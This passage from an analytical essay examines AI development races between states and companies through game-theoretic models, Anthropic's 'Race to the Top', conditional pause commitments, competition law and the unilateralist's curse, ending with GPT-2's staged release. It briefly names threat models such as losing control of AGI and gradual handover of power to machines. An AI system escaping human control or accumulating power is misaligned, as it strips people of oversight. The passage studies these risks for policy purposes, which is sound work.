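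Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine this problem between countries. They reject the view that a state should put speed first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its adversaries. AGI here means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every intellectual task. They argue mainly from national self-interest and write mostly about the United States and China, but they think the same points also defeat a moral case for racing.

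They believe that hurrying increases several independent dangers. People could lose control of AGI, or whoever controls it could use it to dominate everyone else. A state that feared falling behind might start a preventive war. Rapid change could bring down institutions one after another, or people could gradually hand over power to machines because competition rewards it. Technical research on making AI systems act as their designers intend would directly address only the loss of control. The other dangers also need laws and agreements, which take time.

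Racing also undermines the safety research that racers count on. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. And a test that reveals a dangerous ability is of little use to a developer that won't stop for fear of falling behind.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would gain as much as racers expect. A small lead might not be enough to dominate anyone, and a large lead is hard to keep when rivals can steal a model, imitate it by training on its outputs or sabotage the data centre.

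A supporter of racing can answer that if the rival is already racing, most of these dangers exist anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, but they think no rival is certain to. By racing, a state gives its rivals a reason to believe they must race too, so its prediction that they will race may come true because it acted on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and that researchers still moved between countries, which they would not expect in a real race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still find that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

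This evidence is about governments, and it does little to show that companies would stop. Frontier developers already compete for customers and staff, and if one left, the rest would probably continue. But companies can also create the race they cite as a reason to build. Suppose two companies each build because they expect the other to. Both predictions are correct, but if either company stopped, the other would lose its reason to continue. Neither can use its prediction as an excuse until it has tried to find out whether the other would stop if it did.

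### Anthropic's reasons for building

The best-known company argument for joining the field is that a developer can influence how its rivals behave. Amodei thought that the chance of an AI disaster depended on how developers trained their models, how well they could see what was happening inside them and whether they would hold one back if something looked wrong. He recalls that people used to imagine the chance as set, like a roll of the dice. He helped found Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make its own models safer and lead others to do the same. The total risk would then be lower than if Anthropic did not exist, as the strong version of the argument requires.

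Amodei calls this influence on other companies the "Race to the Top". He uses the term to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public can supervise the industry better if it has detailed analyses of the risks. Amodei's most concrete example is recruitment. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

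Amodei admits a "real tension" in this strategy. A leading company has more influence on the others, but its lead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. However, he is judging his own company, and the good effects are easier to see than the bad ones. Outsiders can notice when a rival copies a safety practice, but they may never learn that the rival also started a training run earlier to keep up.

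Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is drawing its competitors into two races, one to better practices and the other to superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the first race makes up for the second. He also points to Amodei's concession that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could have some of the same influence from second place. Mowshowitz likes the recruitment method but worries that it could mislead. Candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, and other companies may then overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

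The dispute is partly about how much influence Anthropic would lose in second place and how much less its rivals would hurry. Second place would be better if Anthropic lost little influence and its rivals hurried much less, and worse if it lost a lot and they hurried only slightly less.

### When joining lowers the total risk

A calculation with invented figures shows which quantities matter. Suppose a rival working alone has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful developer, whose system would carry a 5% risk, is considering whether to compete. If it does, each company is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system finished can cause the catastrophe.

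If the rival's risk stays at 10%, the careful developer's entry lowers the total risk to 7.5%, the average of 5% and 10%. But the rival may cut its safety testing to keep up. If this raises its risk to 20%, the total becomes 12.5%, and the careful developer has made the world more dangerous even though it is four times as safe as its rival. The break-even point is 15%, because the average of 5% and 15% is the 10% that the rival would have imposed alone.

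More generally, let *p* be the entrant's chance of finishing first and *c* the risk from its own system. Let *a* be the rival's risk if it works alone and *r* its risk if it has competition. Entry lowers the total risk if *pc* + (1 − *p*)*r* is less than *a*. A company that only wants to win tries to raise *p*, while the Race to the Top is meant to lower *r*. But the effort to lead may also raise *r*, which is the difficulty Amodei describes.

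The break-even point moves a good deal if one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

| Assumption | Highest rival risk at which entry still helps |
|---|---|
| The original figures | 15% |
| The entrant has only a one-in-four chance of finishing first | 11.7% |
| Competition also makes the entrant hurry, so its own risk is 8% | 12% |
| Without the entrant, there is a one-in-five chance that nobody builds the system | 11% |
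| Both companies finish, and either system can cause a catastrophe independently | 5.3% |

The conclusion depends most on the assumption that only the first system matters. That assumption is plausible if the company that finishes first could use its system to stop the other system from doing harm. It is much less plausible for misuse, since criminals can use whichever model has the weaker safeguards. When both systems are dangerous, a second developer adds a second chance of disaster, so the careful company's entry reduces the overall risk only if its example roughly halves its rival's risk.

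Several kinds of evidence would narrow the estimates. The time it took companies to match each other's capabilities in the past shows how long replacement takes and how likely each company is to finish first. Outside evaluators could test both companies' models in the same way and judge which is safer. The entrant shouldn't make that judgement itself, because almost any company can persuade itself that it is the careful one.

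The effect on the rival is harder to measure. Evaluators would need to know whether the rival shortened its testing or moved a launch forward after the entrant released a model, and whether there is evidence in internal documents or from former staff that competition was the reason. They would also need to know which safety practices the rival adopted only because the entrant had them. This evidence could show whether the rival had become safer or more dangerous, but it wouldn't be enough to reliably estimate the probability of catastrophe.

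### The hacking model and its successor

The developer in the test case expects two rivals to match its model in about six months, which is too late to excuse a general release now. Nobody else yet offers criminals a tool this powerful, so attacks with it in those six months would happen only because the developer had released it. Even after that, the rivals might sell only to customers they had checked. The weak version of the argument would be more convincing if a rival made an equally capable model available to everyone, because withholding this one would then protect very few people.

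Until then, the likely arrival of similar models is a strong reason to give defenders access to the model. They need to repair their software before anyone else has the capability, and a developer that withheld its model from them too would waste its lead. The same reasoning supports a staged release. Fear of careless rivals can also be a reason to lobby for export controls, which might delay the rivals' models. That fear doesn't justify breaking into rivals' computers, because nobody else is about to do that if the developer doesn't.

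The strong version applies most directly to the successor, since a long pause could let a careless rival take the lead. But with a six-month lead, the developer can pause for part of that time and still be ahead. It should announce the pause and its reasons, offer to extend it if the rivals also slow down, and watch what they do. If they carry on, and outside evaluators find their models more dangerous, the case for resuming gets stronger as the lead shrinks. Even then, the developer would need evidence that its return wouldn't make the rivals cut their own precautions so much that the harm outweighed the benefit of its care.

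## Restraint when rivals do not restrain themselves

When a developer decides whether to pause, it and its rivals have to guess what each other will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, describes two situations that look alike but need different remedies. In both, two developers decide at the same time whether to hold (slow down for the sake of safety) or race. Each number is a measure of how good an outcome is for a developer, counting everything it cares about.

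| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races, the other holds | Racer 4, holder 0 | Racer 3, holder 0 |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Racing is therefore better by 1 whatever the value of *p*. Both developers race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held.

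In the assurance game, if the rival holds with probability *p*, holding is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Holding is therefore better when *p* is above one half. A developer in this game races only because it fears that its rival will, so good evidence that the rival is holding would be enough to stop it. The same evidence would not stop a developer in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better whatever the rival does.

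The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ in whether a developer would rather win alone than have everyone hold back. Its preference depends on how much the winner gains, how long the lead would last and how dangerous a hurried system would be to the company that built it. A company that expects lasting dominance and trusts its own hurried work is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it thinks a hurried system could kill its own staff along with everyone else, it is probably in an assurance game. Companies can disagree about these risks and rewards, and one developer that prefers to win alone can give all the others a reason to race.

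The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs. If holding alone would ruin a company, giving it −4 instead of 0, the rival must be at least 83% likely to hold for holding to be the better choice. More rivals also make assurance harder. With the original payoffs and two rivals who decide independently, each must be about 71% likely to hold if a single racer is enough to spoil the restraint.

Developers in a prisoner's dilemma can still have reason to show restraint if they expect to meet again. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round. If a developer that races first gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later one, holding back is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is always at least one in three. That condition is plausible for ordinary product launches, but it fails if one company could win the whole contest in a single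 round.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five factors that favour cooperation, each corresponding to a number in these games. Cooperation is more likely when trust (the chance that the rival holds back), shared upside (the value of both holding back) and shared downside (the harm if both race) are high. It is also more likely when exposure (what a developer loses by holding back alone) and advantage (what it gains by racing alone) are low.

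Askell and colleagues suggest joint safety research and more outside oversight, both of which can build trust. Trust may be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone also has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for racing while the other developer holds back would cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 and turn the dilemma into an assurance game.

### How much safety a race leaves

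Developers also choose how much care to take while racing. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that each choose a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's progress is its capability minus *s*, because care slows the team down. The team with the most progress builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

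A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*, and its expected payoff is then the same number. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore prefers to overtake if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so *d*/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's system has only a 20% chance of being safe. If enmity falls to one half, the chance rises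 to 40%.

More teams make the race more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of 1/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five run an 80% risk.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can also increase the danger. Teams that discover they are close in capability cut their precautions sharply. Two teams that know each other's capabilities are one third apart on average, so at maximum enmity the average risk is about 67%, compared with 50% when they know nothing. This is a problem for proposals that developers reveal how advanced their models are. It is less of a problem for proposals that they reveal their precautions, because in the model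 no team can see a rival's safety level before choosing its own.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two players compete to be first to deploy AGI, which is worth *V*, costs *I* to deploy and is safe with probability *π*. If it is safe, the follower gets a share *S* of the value. If it is unsafe, both players lose *D*.

- The leader expects (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*.
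- The follower expects *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it does not affect the choice between them. If *S* is below one half, a player prefers to lead whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large the catastrophe would be.

In an invented example, the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), deployment costs 1, the chance of safety is 90%, and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. Each player prefers leading to following once *V* exceeds 1.1, but the leader expects to gain overall only if *V* exceeds 12.2. In the range between those values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", a player deploys despite expecting a loss. When both players' losses are counted, deployment is worthwhile only if *V* exceeds 23.3. A worse catastrophe would raise the 12.2 and 23.3 thresholds but leave the 1.1 threshold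 unchanged.

A player hurries more if it believes it is more careful than its rival. If a player in this example thinks its own system would be 90% safe and its rival's only 85%, going first is worth an extra 5 to it, because going first lowers the expected loss from catastrophe. It would then deploy even if AGI had no economic value. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and cites Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as people who reason this way.

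The danger cancels out because, in the model, a player that declines to lead becomes a follower, and its rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. Neither player can create a period in which both wait, even though Tan assumes that more research time makes systems safer. If holding back gained even a few months in which nobody deployed, waiting would be less dangerous than leading, and a worse catastrophe would be a stronger reason to wait.

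Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to race before a race has started. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the catastrophe would be severe enough. The two models differ mainly on whether a developer can assume that its rival will accelerate, and that assumption is also the weakest premise of the replaceability argument.

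Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and proposes sharing the value of winning instead. In Tan's example, promising the follower about 48% of that value would delay deployment until deploying was worthwhile for the two developers jointly. Tan would also require each developer to deposit money that it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice *D*, which nobody could pay when the risk is a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still delay deployment somewhat. Monitoring would calm developers while their rivals were far behind, but it could set off a last-minute rush to deploy when a rival came close.

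### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that players calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people actually play such a game. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant acted as a company competing with another for "technological supremacy".

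In each round, a Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half steps. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

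The winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of this was the proportion of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. This table shows the earnings under those rules for a game of average length (nine rounds) if each player sticks to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One always Unsafe, the other always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
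|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 109 and 5 | 61 each | 64% |
| 60% | 59 each | 49 and 5 | 27 each | 56% |
| 90% | 59 each | 12 and 5 | 7 each | 56% |

With a maximum risk of 10%, racing was the better choice whatever the rival did. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs of these fixed policies formed an assurance game. But players could also mix Safe and Unsafe rounds, and a single Unsafe round was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe. Doing this in a nine-round game would earn about 99 units even at the highest risk, so players always had an incentive to get slightly ahead.

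Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither came true. People chose Unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90% maximum risk, with a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices in the race. The researchers later added a group with a 10% maximum risk, which chose Unsafe more often than the others by about a third of a standard deviation. But 67 of its 97 members were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group, so the lower risk may not explain the whole difference.

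The researchers chose the analyses behind the headline findings after seeing the results. The clearest finding is that people were more likely to take risks after their rivals did. In the main analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round by 1.8 to 2.4. In another analysis, which accounted for differences between pairs in their general level of risk-taking, the figure was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

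The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis (p = 0.113). After a round in which only the player had chosen Unsafe, their estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again rose slightly the further ahead they were.

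A laboratory game like this can show that ordinary people will take risks in response to a rival's risks, even without hostility or much money at stake, but not how often companies do so. A board has lawyers, investors and months to decide, and it can talk to its rivals. The setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody had to decide whether to endanger outsiders. Some developers might be more careful if other people's lives were at stake, and others less careful because they would bear only part of the harm.

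### Whether the duty changes

Developers also need to know what they owe when some of their rivals don't fulfil a duty they all share. Philosophers call this situation partial compliance. Suppose the developer in the test case and its two rivals each ought to pay $20 million to repair software that their models put at risk, but one rival pays nothing.

Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), would ask the other two for $20 million each and no more. He sees helping others as a shared project, and thinks it unfair if one person's burden grows because someone else shirks. He limits only how much people must sacrifice, so they may still have to change what they do. If the original repairs have become pointless, a developer should spend its $20 million on something more useful.

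David Miller reaches a similar answer in *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011), but for a different reason. He argues that those who have done their fair share have met the demands of justice, and that those who have not are responsible for the remaining harm. The two developers might do more out of humanity, but nobody could demand it of them as a matter of justice.

Anja Karnein disagrees in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014). She accepts that the extra burden is unfair, but argues that the complaint is against the defaulter and doesn't excuse the others from helping people in need. On her view, each of the two should pay $30 million and may try to recover $10 million from the third. This seems right if a hospital is waiting for the repairs, since the hospital has done nothing unfair. But no court will make the defaulter repay them, so a company that reliably shirked could leave the most conscientious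 ones paying for everything.

A duty might also shrink when others do not fulfil it. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a person who kept all his promises where nobody else did would make himself prey to others. His argument is most persuasive when a duty is worth fulfilling only if others fulfil it too. A joint slowdown is partly such a duty. If three developers agree to wait six months so that safety researchers can catch up, but two of them keep developing, the third may gain the researchers very little time by waiting.

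A developer's duty not to endanger people with its own product doesn't depend on what its rivals do. A factory may not poison a river just because the factory upstream does. Nor can a developer make up for a rival's reckless release by refraining more, since it must already refrain from any reckless release of its own. A rival's failure to pause may therefore release a developer from a joint pause, but it doesn't permit the developer to remove the safeguards from its own models. The developer should still put the money and time it would have given up for the pause towards lowering the risk in some other way, and Murphy's limit gives a reasonable minimum for how much.

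### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer that is unwilling to pause alone can make a conditional commitment, a promise to act in a certain way if rivals do the same or if a stated event occurs. OpenAI's Charter contains an early example, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) calls the "Assist Clause". OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

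A promise like this could lower the pressure at the end of a race, because a leader that believed it would have less reason to hurry. But the Charter doesn't say which projects count as value-aligned or how close to building AGI they must be. OpenAI would have to judge a competitor's values and prospects, and an unfavourable judgement would let it keep competing. A leader unsure whether the clause covers it won't feel safe enough to slow down.

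In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), which Felstead describes, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more definite trigger for a pause. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work. They investigate the danger, add safeguards and resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Because a failed test starts the pause, companies need not all accept a general slowdown in advance, but they must agree on the tests and on which models count as similar.

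In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" provided its closest rivals could be shown to be doing so too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out the conditions. Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts and ends the pause and who decides disputes. A further passage, quoted in *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026), adds that nobody must be able to use the slowdown to get ahead in secret.

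The blog Tech Trenches calls Anthropic's proposal to pause if other developers agree "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. The arithmetic supports the critics. If a pause needs five other developers to agree and each is independently 80% likely to do so, the chance that all five agree is only about 33%. Anthropic also wrote that it "expects" to pause, which is weaker than a promise.

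In an assurance game, however, a conditional promise can be valuable even if making it requires no sacrifice. If developers each want to hold back but fear being the only one to do so, they can discover that they share this position by saying so. Calls for restraint without such assurance have a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow.

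A conditional promise becomes more credible if the developer carries out the parts that don't depend on rivals. Anthropic said it would research and help build the systems needed to verify a pause, and outsiders can judge whether it has done so. It could also promise smaller steps in return for partial cooperation, such as a month's delay if two named rivals delay, so that one refusal would not cancel the whole promise. Anthropic later decided to postpone a training run regardless of what rivals did, but Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides when that delay ends.

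### Competition law as an obstacle

A promise to slow down if rivals do the same can become an agreement between competitors, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements (the "rule of reason"), but they normally condemn an agreement to limit output without hearing any justification. Felstead argues that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

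The legal risk depends on the form of the pause. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, and Felstead assesses each:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
- The developers sign a contract to pause when a model fails its tests. This carries a considerable risk, because they are agreeing to restrict supply.
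- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still makes the others stop.
- A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it do not break competition law.

The measures that would let developers trust each other, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove in court that they had an agreement. A court might strike down the agreement even if its purpose was safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient if the agreement addressed catastrophic risks to outsiders, but a company that tested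 this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

Competition rules are there for a good reason, because a joint pause could also protect the leading companies from cheaper competitors. By June 2026 the US competition authorities had opened a public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on safety. Felstead prefers a statute that would require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Amodei likewise says that only a law can secure widespread compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

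A developer that could pause alone can't use competition law as an excuse not to, but it should be careful about how it invites rivals to join. The Federal Trade Commission has treated even an unaccepted invitation to collude as unfair competition, so a developer with a proposal for its rivals would do better to take it to regulators first.

### A leader with two rivals

In the test case, the developer has a duty not to give criminals a powerful hacking tool, whether or not its rivals show restraint. General release therefore remains wrong even if rivals plan to release their own models. If a rival did so, the developer's release would add less harm, but the rival's conduct would not itself justify that release. Withholding the model and carefully staging its release are both consistent with this duty.

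A developer can best make up for what its rivals fail to do by equipping defenders. It should pay at least its fair share of the repairs. If its rivals contribute nothing and hospitals remain exposed, it should pay more, as Karnein argues, until doing so would endanger its ability to keep helping.

The developer should pause the successor without waiting for its rivals, because with a six-month lead it loses little at first by pausing alone. It should let an outside evaluator confirm the pause, and publish the review date and the evidence that would persuade it to continue the pause. If the rivals are plainly still racing at the review, the developer may resume before its lead is gone, with its safeguards intact, and should put what it would have lost in a longer pause into repairs and safety research.

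Breaking into the rivals' computers to obstruct them would give them a good reason to race. Lobbying for a law that imposes the same pause on all three companies is much better, because no company would have to pause alone.

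## When several developers judge the same step separately

For now, only the developer in the test case can release a model that finds and exploits software flaws at scale. Once its two rivals catch up, any one of the three companies can put that capability in criminals' hands, whatever the other two think. A bad release then becomes more likely, even if all three are careful and want what is best for everyone.

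When any one of several well-meaning agents can take a step alone, somebody will take harmful steps too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In 1859, for example, the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting, expecting them to do little harm, and they became one of the country's worst pests. Even if many other landowners had thought importing rabbits was a bad idea, their judgment alone would not have stopped him.

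### How the mistakes add up

Suppose a step has a true value *V*, counting its good and bad effects on everyone. Nobody knows *V*, so each developer estimates it and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. The errors in these estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a developer is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

If *V* is −1, the step does more harm than good, and a developer wrongly approves it only if its error is greater than 1. This happens with probability *p*, which is about 16%. All *N* developers hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This comes to 40% for three developers and 58% for five. The chance rises even though no developer is more reckless than before, because the step goes ahead if even the most optimistic developer alone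 approves it.

The curse is worst for steps that are only mildly harmful. With five developers, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 84% if *V* is −0.5 and 11% if it is −2. All five rarely decline a good step. If *V* is +1, this happens in only about one in 10,000 cases.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone is acting for the common good, but a company that earns money from a release is likely to overrate its value. If each of the five estimates is 0.5 too high on average, the chance that someone takes the step worth −1 rises from 58% to 84%.

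Real developers' errors are also correlated. Developers read the same research, run similar tests and hire each other's staff, so they may all miss the same danger. This table shows what happens to the step worth −1 as the correlation between five developers' errors rises, both when each decides alone and when they hold a binding majority vote.

| Correlation between errors | At least one approves | A majority approves |
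|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 14% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

If the five developers' errors have a correlation of 1, all five make the same mistakes. The curse disappears, but a vote is then no better than one developer's opinion. A developer that wants a second opinion should therefore get it from someone who tests models differently.

### The principle of conformity

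Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people who are acting for the common good and could each take or block a step alone. Under this principle, they should become less willing to act on their own judgement, by just enough to cancel the curse. They can do this in three ways.

One remedy is to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. But the developers may not know about each other, and people often still disagree after a full discussion. Sharing can also be dangerous, because a developer can't show its rivals how its model breaks into a bank, for example, without teaching them to do it.

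A developer can also adjust its judgement without talking to anyone. It should ask what the step would be worth if every other developer had decided against it, because its approval changes the outcome only in that case. If it is the only one in favour, that is evidence that it has overestimated the step's value. Experienced auction bidders bid less than they think an item is worth for the same reason, since the highest bidder has probably overvalued it.

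In the model, this means setting a bar higher than zero. If the true values of possible steps vary around zero as much as the errors do, the best bar is 0.54 for two developers and 1 for four. With the bar at 1, the chance that at least one of four developers takes the step worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%. But all four would pass up a step worth +1 about 6% of the time, instead of almost never. Real companies can't measure the value of a release this precisely, but the correction is clearly upward, and it grows with the number of companies.

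The remaining way is to let the group decide. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that each member keeps its own opinion but doesn't act on it alone. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, because it leaves only one judge. More sensibly, people can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote or, if they can't hold one, imagine how it would go. National laws are not enough when a step affects the whole world, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest.

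Deciding who should vote is hard. If only companies able to release a dangerous model can vote, the vote excludes the millions of people the model might harm. It also excludes any company that stopped building such models because it thought them too dangerous, which tilts the result towards release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. The board would bring in more judges, but as proposed it would not decide whether the developer may release the model at all.

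### Whether dissenters are usually right

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society often copes with the curse already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should almost certainly pass it on even if a computer screen flags possible side effects, because the later stages of drug development are there to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. Regulators still have few ways to stop a bad model before its release, so AI lacks most of the later checks that protect patients from a bad drug.

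*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, objects more bluntly that a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. Loyalty, fear of punishment and the habit of going along with others already hold most people back. The post lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands.

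Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and call this embarrassing. They suggest that people may remember the lone actors who succeeded better than those who failed. People in the past may also have deferred too much to authority, so that the unilateralist's curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence, or humanity's bet on science may simply have been lucky. If people still defer too much, correcting only for the curse could make things worse.

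The examples are less troubling for a rule about releasing AI models. The slaveholders who opposed Tubman were not well-meaning people who had misjudged the common good. A commenter on the blog post makes a similar point about Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, because many of the people who kept the papers secret were involved in what the papers revealed. Likewise, an employee who exposes a danger inside an AI company needn't defer to colleagues who have an interest in keeping it secret. The company itself is in a different position. Investors and customers reward it for releasing models, so it is under much less pressure to conform than Galileo was.

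### Releasing, withholding and vetoing

The curse applies most clearly to publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copies back. A leak has the same effect. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The curse is milder when a developer sells access through its own servers, because it can still close accounts, although that doesn't undo past attacks.

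Withholding, by contrast, keeps a capability out of circulation only if every developer that has it holds back. A developer that withholds its model therefore can't impose its caution on the others, and has little reason to suspect that the unilateralist's curse has made it too cautious. The exception is when only one developer has the capability, because its refusal then decides for everyone until another developer develops it too.

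The curse reverses when any one party can block a good step, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. Suppose a joint pause would be worth +1 and needs the agreement of five developers. The same arithmetic as before gives a 58% chance that at least one wrongly refuses. A developer with mild doubts about such a pause should therefore join it.

### GPT-2 as a test

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. It released a much smaller version but withheld the full model, its training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited the risks of fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss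 the implications. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this was a sensible precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and other groups soon caught up:

- In May it released a version with 355 million parameters.
- In June Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a copy of the full-size model and planned to publish it. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers. With OpenAI's help he also found that his copy was much weaker than the original, but in *Addendum* he explained that someone might still use it as a shortcut to a better one.
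- In August OpenAI released a version with 774 million parameters. OpenAI had by then spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had published a full-size model. NVIDIA had trained one more than five times as large.
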